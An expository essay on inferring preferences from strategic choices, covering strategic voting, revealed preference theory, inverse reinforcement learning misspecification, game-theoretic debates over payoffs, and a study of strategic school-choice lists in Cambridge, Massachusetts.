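# Inferring Preferences from Strategic Choices, and What It Means for Learning Human Values

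## How a strategic choice can hide what someone prefers

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists use it to estimate demand and to judge who would gain or lose from a new tax, and AI developers use it to train systems on human behaviour and human ratings. Both usually assume that people tend to take the option they like best. Strategic choices break that assumption. A person chooses strategically when they pick an option partly for its effect on what other people, or a learning system, will do.

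Suppose a voter prefers candidate A to B and B to C in an election won by whoever gets the most votes. Polls show B and C tied and A with no chance, so the voter chooses B, hoping to keep C from winning. An observer who assumes that people vote for their favorite candidate will wrongly conclude that this voter prefers B to A, even though the voter would pick A if they could decide the winner alone.

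The vote is nonetheless rational. Stephenson, Aldrich and Blais (2018), in *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting*, give the rule behind it. One ballot changes who wins only when it makes or breaks a tie, so a voter who cares about the result has to weigh the ties that might occur. Put the value of A winning at 1, of C winning at 0, and of B winning at s, somewhere in between. The voter does best by backing B whenever

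s > (chance of deciding between A and C, or among all three) ÷ (chance of deciding between B and C).

If A cannot win, the numerator is zero, and any preference for B over C is enough. Both chances are tiny in a large electorate, but only their ratio matters.

Israel's direct election of a prime minister in 1999 came close to this pattern. Yitzhak Mordechai was running third behind Ehud Barak and the incumbent, Benjamin Netanyahu, and withdrew the day before the vote. Later studies, as Stephenson and colleagues report, found that many citizens had come to see Mordechai as a likely loser and thought their votes better spent on Barak, whom they preferred to Netanyahu. (How often voters in general behave this way is a separate, empirical matter.)

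### Actions, outcomes and strength of preference

The false reading comes from treating an action as an outcome. The voter's action is marking a ballot for B, while the outcome is who holds office afterwards, which also depends on everyone else's ballots. The aim is usually to learn people's preferences over outcomes.

Strategic choices also depend on how strongly a voter prefers one outcome to another. The order A, B, C is an ordinal ranking, which lists outcomes from best to worst but doesn't show the distances between them. Cardinal utility assigns numbers to outcomes so that these distances are meaningful, which is necessary for comparing gambles. Suppose A is trailing but could still win, and the fraction in the rule above is 0.4. A voter with s = 0.5 votes for B, while a voter with s = 0.3 votes for A, even though both rank the candidates in the same order.

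Two voters with different preferences can also cast the same ballot. One may like B best, while the other would much rather have A but votes strategically for B. A sincere voter backs the candidate they like best, whatever other voters do. Stephenson and colleagues point out that in a three-way race at least two-thirds of voters would make the same choice on sincere or strategic grounds, because their favourite is one of the two front-runners. A learner that assumes every ballot is sincere will therefore be right about most people, but it can't tell from the ballots which ones it has got wrong.

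### Why revealed preference suits the shopper

Revealed preference is the oldest formal method for inferring preferences from choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. The idea is that someone who takes x when y was available prefers x to y. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives the exact form for a shopper. If a shopper buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more at the same prices, the shopper has revealed a preference for x over y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict.

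We can chain these comparisons together to test whether a shopper's choices fit a stable ranking. A shopper who has a stable ranking and prefers more to less would never reveal x over y, y over z, and then strictly z over x. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, conversely, if a set of purchases contains no such cycle, some continuous, increasing utility function explains every one of them.

The method works for the shopper because one person's purchases do not change prices, and the shopper takes home what they chose to buy. The shopper also has to know what is in the basket. Beck notes that models of consumer choice usually leave out beliefs because they assume that people have all the relevant information about their options. The inference fails when that assumption is false. Beck repeats the example of Sam, who swallows a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado, which does not show that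 Sam likes wasabi.

Our voter knows exactly what a ballot is, but nobody is offering winners for sale. The menu holds ballots, and each ballot amounts to a gamble over who will win, with odds that the rest of the electorate sets. What the voter reveals by backing B is a preference for one gamble over another. That is a true statement about the voter, and much weaker than "B above A". (Some philosophers would go further: Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues for abandoning the notion of revealed preference, with game theory as the most vivid illustration of its trouble.)

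A consistency test does not reveal the problem either. A voter who sees the same polls before every election and always votes for B never contradicts an earlier vote. Some utility function fits all of these votes, and the simplest one ranks B first.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same idea to sequences of actions rather than single purchases. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as roughly the counterpart of revealed preference. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the set-up with a car. The states are things such as the car's possible positions and orientations, and the actions are the signals sent to the steering wheel and the brake. A transition function gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. A reward function assigns a number to what happens and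 so describes what the driver wants.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with records of a driver's states and actions and searches for a reward function that would account for them. A Bayesian version calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each candidate reward function, then shifts probability towards the candidates that make those actions likely.

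To say how likely an action would be, the learner needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how preferences turn into actions. Skalse and Abate list three in common use. One has the person act optimally. The second is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann or softmax choice. The third, causal entropy maximisation, has the person trade reward against keeping their behaviour random, and leads to a formula much like the second. In its simplest form the noisily rational model is

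P(a) ∝ exp(β · u(a)),

where P(a) is the probability of taking action a, u(a) is its utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choice is random; as β grows without limit the person always picks the best. With β = 1 and two options whose utilities differ by 1, the person takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time. Only differences in utility matter, since adding ten to every option changes nothing.

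The formula is used unusually widely. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that econometricians and machine-learning researchers arrived at nearly the same mathematics separately. The two fields explain the randomness differently. Econometricians assume that each person picks the best option but sees things about the options that the observer cannot. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still describe the Boltzmann formulation as the standard one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare two outputs of an AI system and the system learns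 from their verdicts. In this formulation, the probability of preferring one output depends on β times the difference between the two rewards.

### Five votes for B

An election with three candidates is a short decision problem with one state and three possible actions, followed by a result. Suppose a voter's true utilities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the gap between A and B is 1. A noisily rational learner with β = 1 observes the voter and treats a vote for a candidate as a choice of that candidate.

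The learner compares two hypotheses. Under the true ranking, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, and the formula gives a vote for B a probability of about 24 per cent. Under the wrong ranking, the values are swapped and the probability is about 67 per cent. Each vote for B therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong ranking by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e, or about 2.7. If the learner starts from even odds and treats the votes as independent evidence about one fixed ranking, it quickly comes to favour the wrong ranking.

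| Votes for B | Odds on the wrong ranking | Probability the learner gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

More data makes this learner more confident but not more accurate, because the error does not come from a small sample. In Skalse and Abate's general account, a learner with unlimited data settles on a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the learner's behavioural model were true. When the model is false, a problem they and others call misspecification, that reward function can be wrong. In this case, it wrongly ranks B first.

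Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the inferred preferences are right. Rawat and Rust stress that a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still yield the wrong rewards if its identifying assumption is wrong. The learner in the example will keep correctly predicting votes for B until the polls change.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is especially harmful, and that a noisily rational model with a fitted β can approximate many known human biases. This gives some reason to hope that adjusting β would help, but in the voter's case a lower β only slows the mistaken inference. At β = 0.1, it takes fifty votes instead of five to reach odds of 148 to 1 that the voter prefers B. Estimating β from the votes themselves makes the error worse, because the fitted β rises when a person picks B every time and so looks like a highly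 reliable chooser who strongly prefers B.

If C is taken off the ballot, the same voter votes for A. But as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes, the noisily rational model obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. If the learner sees five votes for B in three-way races and five for A in two-way races, the two sets of evidence cancel exactly. It returns to even odds between A and B and treats the inconsistency as noise, even though the record contains none and the voter chose sensibly all ten times.

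*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) calls the faulty step grounding. Its formula for human choice includes a grounding function, which maps each option a person can pick to the behaviour, or the range of possible behaviours, whose reward the person is assumed to care about. When a person demonstrates a task to a robot, the mapping is trivial, because the trajectory they show is the one they want. The learner in the voting example grounds "a ballot for B" in "B wins", but should ground it in a spread of probabilities over all three winners. Even a perfect model of how people maximise reward would not correct a learner's mistake about what the options lead to.

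### Strategy toward people and strategy toward the learner

People act strategically toward each other in much of ordinary life, as they do in voting. A buyer walks away from a price they would gladly pay because the seller may lower it. A student doesn't list their favourite school first on an application because they are unlikely to get in, and using their first choice on it may cost them a place at their second. The buyer and the student would make the same choices if the learner were absent or used a different behavioural model.

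People who know that a system is learning from their choices may choose differently to influence what it learns. Someone may skip a song they enjoy because they do not want a streaming service to recommend too many others like it. A rater who compares chatbot answers may mark down a good one to steer the system away from a style they dislike. Each choice depends on how the person expects the system to interpret it, so changing the system can change the data it receives.

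People may also choose strategically to help the learner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a person who wants a robot to learn the right objective and can work out how the robot draws its inferences. This person may do better by performing the task less well than they could, if that makes the objective clearer, and the paper concludes that designers "should *expect*" users to do so. If a learner assumes that people simply perform the task as well as they can, its model is wrong whether they exaggerate to help it or to manipulate it.

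### Why strategy is not error

Most research on misreading people's choices has concerned mistakes, biases and weakness of will, where the person fails to do what serves their own ends. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette and still miss what the smoker values. In another example, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in. From three outings, two with donut stops and one with a café meal, the paper's model, which allows for temptation, inferred a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for donuts.

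A person's mistakes can give a learner the same false confidence as strategic choices can. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The learner assumed that Alice acted optimally apart from random noise. After six days it was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she did the work on the ninth day, its estimate returned to about where it had started. With the strategic voter, however, nothing the learner observes will reduce its confidence as long as B and C stay level and A has no real chance of winning.

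Biased and strategic choices need different treatment. When a bias has distorted a choice, it makes sense to infer what the person would have chosen with a clearer head, or to trust the choice less. Horter and colleagues take the second approach. They use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias produced a rater's verdict, and they give suspect verdicts a lower β. A strategic vote contains no such bias to detect, since the voter is already thinking clearly and would vote for B again on reflection. Discounting the vote would throw away evidence that is good once we know what it is evidence of.

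The line between strategy and error is not always sharp. A voter who misreads the polls may abandon A when A could have won, making the vote both strategic and mistaken. Evans and colleagues also describe Beth, who takes the long way to the café because she knows she would give in if she passed the donut shop. Like a strategic voter, she plans ahead, but she is anticipating her own later choice. No other person or learner is involved, and she needs the detour only because of her weakness of will.

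### What the ballot still shows

The voter's ballot still gives some evidence of their preferences. Three candidates allow six strict rankings. In a one-round, winner-takes-all race, a voter who cares only about who wins never gains by voting for the candidate they like least, so a vote for B rules out the two rankings that put B last. If we also know that the voter has seen polls showing A has no real chance of winning, we can rule out a third ranking, because anyone who liked C better than B would have voted for C. The three remaining rankings all put B above C and differ only in whether A comes first, second or third.

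So even a learner that fully understands this election learns nothing from the ballot about where the voter ranks A, and more ballots cast under the same polls would not help. Views on preference inference differ on what could reveal A's rank, if anything can. The possibilities include elections with different odds, a voting rule that rewards honest voting, and evidence other than behaviour.

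## The view that choices define preferences

If we say it is a mistake to infer from a ballot for B that the voter likes B, we assume that the voter's ranking of the candidates exists apart from the ballot. Some economists and philosophers reject that assumption. They hold that a preference is a pattern in what a person chooses, or would choose, so an observer who knew the whole pattern would know everything about the person's preferences. The best version of this view correctly describes the strategic voter's preferences, so strategic choices are not the easy refutation they appear to be.

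### Samuelson's aim

By the 1930s economists had largely stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity of pleasure. John Hicks and Roy Allen built the theory of demand on ordinal rankings alone, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still thought of preferences as mental evaluations that people act on. Samuelson wanted to remove this mental element too. In his 1938 paper he tried to derive the restrictions on consumer demand from observable purchases because, according to Beck, he thought things nobody could measure were an unsound basis for a science.

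Samuelson ruled out only contradictions between two purchases, which gave him most of what ordinal utility theory implied about demand. Hendrik Houthakker supplied the rest in 1950 by also ruling out contradictory cycles of three or more purchases. Economists could then derive the same implications for demand from a theory about purchases alone as from a theory about preferences.

That equivalence suggests reversing the roles of preference and choice. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, older utility theory starts from preference and derives choice, whereas revealed preference theory starts from choice and treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of it. Beck calls the resulting position behaviourism about economics. On this position, saying that someone prefers x to y means only that they would choose x in certain circumstances where y is available.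 The claim applies only to "preference" as a technical term in economics, so an economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and be describing her state of mind.

One attraction of this view is that economists mostly have data about choices, and a theory about choices doesn't require them to infer anything about the mind. The theory is also general, because it applies to anyone who chooses consistently, whatever they are thinking. People who train systems on clicks or ratings have the same kind of data and the same reasons to find the view convenient.

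### Binmore and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The shopper acts alone, but the game theorist Ken Binmore extended the idea to games, where each person's result also depends on what others do. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) quotes Binmore at length to dispute him, and the central example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adam and Eve each play Dove (cooperate) or Hawk (don't), without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoffs, the numbers that represent how each player ranks the results, with Adam's first.

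| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam plays Dove** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Adam plays Hawk** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both players do better if both play Dove than if both play Hawk. Yet each does better with Hawk whatever the other does, so Hawk is a dominant strategy. Many people have felt that this reasoning must be flawed, and that sensible players who saw that it leaves both worse off would cooperate.

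Binmore thinks they have misunderstood what the payoffs are. He separates building a game from analysing it. When the game is built, its payoffs must reflect everything that motivates a player, including sympathy, guilt and the wish to keep a promise. The analyst can't then add a new motive to explain why Adam might be kind.

Binmore finds the payoffs by asking what Adam would do if he already knew Eve's move. If Adam would choose Hawk knowing that Eve had chosen Dove, we write a larger number for him where he plays Hawk against her Dove (4) than where both play Dove (3). If he would also choose Hawk knowing that she had chosen Hawk, we write 2 for Hawk and 1 for Dove. Adam would then choose Hawk whichever move he knew Eve had made, so if he is consistent, he will also choose it when he can only guess. In Binmore's words, "a consistent player must choose a strongly dominant strategy."

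Binmore insists that Hawk is assigned the greater utility because Adam would pick it. He calls it "nonsense" to say that Adam picks Hawk because it has the greater utility.

If Adam plays Dove, then for Binmore he was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the figures in the table are dollars and Adam cares about Eve's dollars as much as his own. If Eve plays Dove, Dove is worth 6 to him and Hawk is worth 5. If she plays Hawk, Dove is worth 5 to him and Hawk is worth 4. Dove is therefore dominant for him, so his payoffs do not form a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the dollar amounts do.

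Binmore's method also works for the voter who prefers A to B to C. We ask what the voter would do if they knew how everyone else had voted. They would choose A if the other votes left A and B tied, B if B and C were tied, and A if A and C were tied. Those three choices give the true ranking without any claim about the voter's mind. So someone can hold that preferences are patterns of choice without concluding that the voter ranks B first, provided that the pattern includes choices the voter never faced.

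### Cooperating without wanting to

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that people may act as if they had preferences that they do not have, so their conduct need not show how they rank the outcomes. Suppose Adam and Eve both follow a code against letting a partner down. Each would still get more of what they want by playing Hawk against the other's Dove, but both keep to the code and play Dove. Each gets 3 instead of the 2 they would get if both played Hawk, so they satisfy their actual preferences better by acting as if they had different ones. An observer who takes their conduct at face value will wrongly conclude that they like mutual cooperation best.

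Strategic concealment widens the gap between choices and preferences, because a person may prefer that others not find out what they prefer. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* draws on Sen to argue that saying behaviour reveals a ranking presupposes some inner state for it to reveal. Whether a given act expresses that state or serves a covert strategic end is then an empirical question.

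Binmore answers that whatever holds Adam to his code motivates him, so it belongs in the payoffs. Once it is included, Dove becomes Adam's best choice, which means the game was never a Prisoner's Dilemma. This approach is hard to fault as a rule for building models that predict play, but it changes what the payoffs mean. Adam's code is about what he does, namely not betraying Eve, and the revised payoffs combine that with how much he likes the result. If a third party could settle the outcome for him, with no betrayal on his part, the revised payoffs might no longer show which outcome he would welcome most.

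Binmore notes that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They may care about the other player's welfare, or they may be unknowingly following a social norm suited to people who will meet again. Binmore says that both explanations fit the data equally well, and that a utility function fitted to novices will mispredict their choices once they have gained experience. He is warning against inferring people's motives from a good fit, but the same argument applies to inferring how they rank outcomes.

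### What Adam believes about Eve

As the example of Sam's spoonful of wasabi showed, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck describes a standard objection from philosophers of economics, citing Hausman among others. If a change in belief can change a choice without changing the preference, then the choice and the preference cannot be the same thing. Hausman argues that economists came to equate the two because they rightly wanted their theories to be testable, but mistook this for a demand to avoid all reference to subjective states.

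In a game, the belief that matters is about the other player. Suppose a second Adam, wary Adam, values mutual Dove at 4, playing Hawk against Eve's Dove at 3, mutual Hawk at 2, and playing Dove against her Hawk at 1. If he thinks Eve will play Dove with probability p, his expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from Hawk and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, from Dove. Hawk is therefore the better choice whenever p is below one half. Wary Adam prefers mutual Dove to every other outcome, but he plays Hawk because he doubts Eve will play Dove. If we see only that he plays Hawk, we can't tell him from the Adam of the dilemma, who would exploit Eve if she cooperated.

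Beck repeats a more everyday case from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give, and is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. The two men behave identically, but Tony's regret, which is not a choice, distinguishes him from Vince.

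Binmore's hypothetical questions would separate these people too. If wary Adam is told that Eve has chosen Dove, he will choose Dove. But the question works by fixing what Adam believes, so the theory must include beliefs from the outset. Beck notes a well-known obstacle to treating beliefs as patterns of behaviour as well, which is that we can work out someone's beliefs from what they do only if we already know their preferences. At least one of the two has to come from something other than behaviour. This is a serious problem for the view, since its point was to manage without mental states.

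### Choices that nobody in the game is offered

Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that we should expect players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to play Hawk. But he denies that their choices in a game could define their payoffs in that same game, and gives two arguments.

The first argument is that an observer sees only equilibrium play. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If the theory is right about Adam and Eve, they both play Hawk every time. The other three outcomes never occur, so an observer can't tell how the players rank them. This is the weaker argument because it assumes equilibrium play, as Lehtinen himself says, and real players stray from equilibrium fairly often, as Binmore's novices do.

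Lehtinen's other argument, which would hold even if every cell filled up, is that the players don't get to choose between every pair of outcomes. Adam picks a row and Eve picks a column, so neither is offered a choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Adam chooses between two gambles. Hawk gives him 4 if Eve plays Dove and 2 if she doesn't, while Dove gives him 3 or 1. If p is again the chance that she plays Dove, Hawk is worth 2p + 2 and Dove 2p + 1. Hawk is worth 1 more whatever p is, but choosing it shows only that Adam prefers the first gamble to the second.

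A third Adam, who enjoys a fight, shows how little this fixes. His payoffs are the original Adam's, raised by 2 when Eve plays Hawk and lowered by 2 when she plays Dove. His payoff from Hawk is still 1 higher than his payoff from Dove in each column, so he plays Hawk whatever he believes Eve will do. He also gives the same answers to Binmore's two questions, yet he ranks mutual Hawk far above mutual Dove.

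| Adam's payoff when | Adam of the dilemma | Wary Adam | Quarrelsome Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| both play Dove | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| he plays Hawk, Eve plays Dove | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| both play Hawk | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| he plays Dove, Eve plays Hawk | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **He plays Hawk** | always | if he thinks Eve likelier to play Hawk than Dove | always |

Other people's ballots can produce a tie between any two candidates, so for every pair there is some hypothetical election in which the voter chooses between them. But none of Eve's moves gives Adam a choice between the peaceful and warlike outcomes.

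When players move in sequence, defining preferences by choices can give a false ranking. In an example from Lehtinen, player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then picks the final outcome. On the left, player 2 chooses between outcomes worth 2 and 0 to player 1. On the right, player 2 chooses between outcomes worth 3 and 0 to player 1. Given their own payoffs, player 2 would pick the outcome worth 2 on the left and the one worth 0 on the right. Player 1 anticipates this and goes left. Defining player 1's preferences by that move would mean ranking the outcome worth 2 above the one worth 3.

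Some pairs of outcomes can't be offered to a person as a choice. Lehtinen borrows an example from Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who then accepts or refuses. Darcy would much rather be accepted than refused, but no choice of his, in the game or outside it, could show this preference, because only Elizabeth can decide which happens.

Binmore can reply that he meant only what players would choose if someone offered them the outcomes directly, not their actual moves in the game. Lehtinen accepts this as a sensible account of what payoffs mean, with two qualifications. First, if we may ask about choices Adam doesn't face, we may also ask whether he would choose mutual Dove over mutual Hawk, and the original Adam would. Binmore's questions, which assume Adam knows Eve's move, therefore have no special status in analyzing a game in which he doesn't. Second, the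 hypothetical reading gives no way to find out what the preferences are. Hausman similarly objects that a theorist who turns from actual to hypothetical choices gives up the ideal of relying only on what can be observed, which was the reason for defining preferences by choices.

### Describing the options correctly

When choices seem not to match preferences, defenders reply that the critic has described the options badly. Sen's best-known example is a guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two and declines when it holds one. The two decisions contradict each other if both are described as choices between an apple and no apple. Binmore answers that the guest likes apples but dislikes being seen to take the last one. Taking the last apple is then a different outcome from taking one of two, so the decisions are consistent. Lehtinen attributes the same argument to Keith Dowding, who defended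 revealed preference against Sen in 2002.

The reply answers Sen's charge of inconsistency, but it relies on knowledge of etiquette, which the observer did not get from watching the bowl. Lehtinen grants that consistency conditions can be a good starting point for working out someone's preferences, a position he associates with Dowding, but he objects that the observer can never tell from choices alone which redescription to use. And with enough freedom to redescribe, no choice could count against the theory. Binmore himself admits something similar about games played in turns, where any behaviour fits a standard method of solution if the analyst may fill in the payoffs afterwards. A theorem discussed later makes this point general.

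The problem is worse when the choices look consistent. Lehtinen imagines a man who loathes milk, dining with hosts who would be gravely insulted if a guest drank less than two glasses. He forces down two glasses on the first visit but can manage only one on the next. An observer who records only "milk" or "no milk" sees him take milk whenever someone offers it, and so finds no inconsistency to investigate, though he refuses it every time at home. The strategic voter's choices look just as consistent.

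### Recent defences

Several philosophers have tried to revive the view since 2020, and Beck sets out their arguments to rebut them. Johanna Thoma imagines someone who drinks coffee most days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. To describe these choices with a consistent preference, an economist has to rank options such as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma doubts that people have such specific attitudes. She concludes that the preferences in economic models are not mental states and are better seen as patterns in choice.

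Beck answers that a preference could be the whole mechanism that produces someone's choices, and that most of this mechanism may never reach awareness. He also thinks this reading explains more. Suppose an observer has watched the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always puts coffee above tea fits the record perfectly and summarizes her actual choices adequately, but it is false as an account of what produces them. A defender can count what she would choose on a meeting day as part of the pattern, but that is the hypothetical version again, and it is still hard to say how anyone would know what she would choose.

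Thoma also proposes that economists describe options as the person sees them, and include a feature only if the person would choose differently when they believed it to be present. Economists could then take account of beliefs without using information about motives. Beck replies that a feature changes someone's choice because they care about it, so an economist who sorts features this way is still using information about motives. He seems right, though Thoma could say that the economist needs to know only that the choice changes and can leave the explanation to psychologists.

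The remaining dispute is about causes. If preferring Hawk is just choosing Hawk, the preference can't explain why Adam chose it. Kate Vredenburgh suggests that explanations by preference link contexts to choices, so that a change in context changes the choice. This works well for someone who drinks tea before meetings but, as Beck points out, badly for the Prisoner's Dilemma. We explain Adam's choice of Hawk by saying that he ranks 4 above 3 and 2 above 1. These are rankings of outcomes, which are not among Adam's options. Restating the explanation as "in this context he picks the better outcome" therefore describes a choice he never makes.

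### Predicting a person and choosing for them

The view is defensible in its hypothetical form, as an account of what it means to prefer one outcome to another, although Darcy is a hard case even for that version. It fails as a method for inferring preferences from observed play, because players' choices also depend on their beliefs and because the players never face most of the comparisons that matter.

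How much this costs a learner depends on what the learner is for. Sugden (1991) describes economists for whom a theory of choice needs no justification beyond predictions that agree with observation. A system that only has to forecast choices in a situation it has already seen can take the same attitude. If Adam and Eve have played Hawk every day for a year and nothing changes, the forecast for tomorrow is Hawk. All three Adams would bear it out, and it makes no difference to the forecast which of them is playing. (Carrying the inferred ranking into a new situation is riskier, and later evidence gives some idea of the cost.)

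Suppose that Adam and Eve let an automated mediator choose both their moves, and that the mediator has a year of mutual Hawk to learn from. If it treats their choices as a ranking of outcomes, it will choose mutual Hawk, which is worth 2 to each, although both would prefer mutual Dove, which is worth 3. It can't safely choose mutual Dove from the record alone either, because a quarrelsome Adam would have left the same record, and his payoff would fall from 4 to 1. The game never let Adam choose between these two outcomes, so the mediator has to ask him which he prefers or find another situation in which he could make that choice himself.

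## The view that preferences can be recovered once the game is known

A situation can reveal whether Adam prefers mutual Dove or mutual Hawk without offering him a direct choice between them. Suppose Eve moves second and Adam knows that she will copy him. Dove now leads to mutual Dove and Hawk to mutual Hawk, so the Adam with the dilemma's preferences plays Dove, while the quarrelsome Adam, who made the same choices in the original game, plays Hawk. An observer who knows the rules and what Adam expects of Eve can infer his preference from his move.

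Economists who study strategic behaviour have turned this idea into a general method. They treat a strategic choice as a sincere choice among lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A family applying to schools, for example, chooses a list that gives it particular chances of admission to different schools. A learner that can calculate those chances can look for the utilities that would make the submitted list the best one available.

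School admissions suit the method because the rules are often public and districts keep the lists applicants submit. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) describes inferring students' preferences from application data as the central challenge for empirical work on school choice.

### How Cambridge filled its kindergartens

Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, studied Cambridge, Massachusetts, where about 400 children a year applied for kindergarten places at 13 schools between 2004 and 2008. Each family submitted a rank-order list of up to three options. The district then ran a procedure that economists call immediate acceptance:

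1. Each child gets a random number for breaking ties.
2. Each school looks only at the children who listed it first. It takes those with a sibling at the school, then those for whom it is one of the two nearest schools, then everyone else, until it runs out of seats. These places are final.
3. Each rejected child goes to the school second on their list, which considers them only for seats that are still empty.
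4. The third round works in the same way, and children still without a place go on to a waiting-list process.

A child who lists a school second therefore loses to every child who listed it first, whatever their priority. The popular schools had no seats left by the second round. "Paid-lunch" children, whose family income was too high for subsidised school meals, competed for a separate quota of seats. In all five years Graham & Parks, the most sought-after school, turned away every paid-lunch child without priority, including those who had listed it first.

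Agarwal and Somaini estimate that the average paid-lunch child had a 22 per cent chance at Graham & Parks by listing it first and practically none by listing it second. At Haggerty, another popular school, the chance fell from 45 per cent to 5 per cent. If a family liked Graham & Parks best and Haggerty next, and listed them in that order, it would probably miss Graham & Parks and almost certainly miss Haggerty too.

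### Evidence that families responded

Before modelling strategy, Agarwal and Somaini checked that families were ranking schools strategically. They used the rule that gives children priority at their two nearest schools, comparing families for whom a school is just barely the second nearest with families for whom it is just barely the third. Both groups live about equally far from the school and should like it about equally well, but only the first has priority there. If everyone listed schools in their true order of preference, the two groups would list it first equally often.

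The chance that a family listed a school first dropped by 5.75 percentage points where priority ended. Among paid-lunch families considering the competitive schools, the drop was 11 points. At schools that rarely turned anyone away, it was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. As a check, the researchers looked at the line between a family's nearest and second-nearest school, where priority is the same on both sides, and found no jump.

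Families might have bought homes on the favoured side of the line because they already wanted the school, which would produce the same pattern without any strategy. The researchers found no sign of this in house prices or in where families lived. The test also can't show that every family was strategic, or that those who were judged their odds correctly. An earlier study in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, found that redrawing neighbourhood boundaries did not change the average quality of the schools families listed that year. Unlike Cambridge, which published its procedure, that district had not made its procedure clear.

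### What a list reveals

Take a family choosing among schools a, b and c. It can always get into c, whose utility we set at 0, and it likes both a and b better than that. A school it doesn't list first is lost. If it believes that listing a first gives a 0.2 chance of a place and listing b first gives a 0.7 chance of a place there, then listing b first tells us that

0.7 · u(b) ≥ 0.2 · u(a), so u(b) ≥ 0.29 · u(a).

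The family might prefer b to a, or it might like a three times as much as b. A learner that assumed the list showed the family's true order of preference would rank b first, but one that understood the rules would not infer an order between them.

Now suppose that school a adds a classroom, so that the chance there rises to 0.6, and the same family, with unchanged preferences, lists a first. This time

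0.6 · u(a) ≥ 0.7 · u(b), so u(b) ≤ 0.86 · u(a).

The family prefers a to b. Together, the two lists place the value of b between 29 and 86 per cent of the value of a, which is more information than a ranking gives, even though the lists contradict each other when taken at face value.

A family's list shows which of the two schools it prefers only when the family puts the harder one to get into first. A family that passes up good odds at b for worse odds at a must prefer a, but one that takes the better odds may just be playing safe. If the chance at a is zero, listing b first is no evidence of which school the family prefers. A voter whose favourite candidate cannot win is in the same position, and an election with different odds would help reveal that voter's preference, as the new classroom does here for the family's.

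Most families apply only once for each child, so researchers usually have to compare different families. Suppose 30 per cent of families list a first in the year with poor odds, and 55 per cent do so after the new classroom opens. If preferences in the two years are alike, then 25 per cent of families value b at between 0.29 and 0.86 times a. Agarwal and Somaini prove more generally that, with enough variation in the odds, the lists determine the distribution of preferences in the population. They warn, however, that a few years of data from one district will usually only narrow the possibilities.

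Distance can provide the missing information. If two families differ only in how far they live from a school, the extra miles lower the school's value to the family farther away by an amount we can measure. We can then learn how much families value a school's other qualities from how quickly they drop it from their lists as distance grows. This works only if families did not choose where to live based on school preferences that the researcher can't observe.

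### From the lists to the preferences

In Cambridge a family could submit any of 1,885 lists. The researchers had to know the chances attached to each one, including lists no family had submitted. They could not estimate these chances by counting how often each list succeeded, because they had only about 2,100 applicants over the five years.

They used the admission rules instead. They drew an imaginary year's applicants at random from the real ones, gave them new tie-breaking numbers, ran the assignment and noted how high a child's priority had to be to enter each school. They did this 1,000 times. A single family hardly affects these cut-offs, so the same simulations give the chances of admission for every possible list and every kind of priority.

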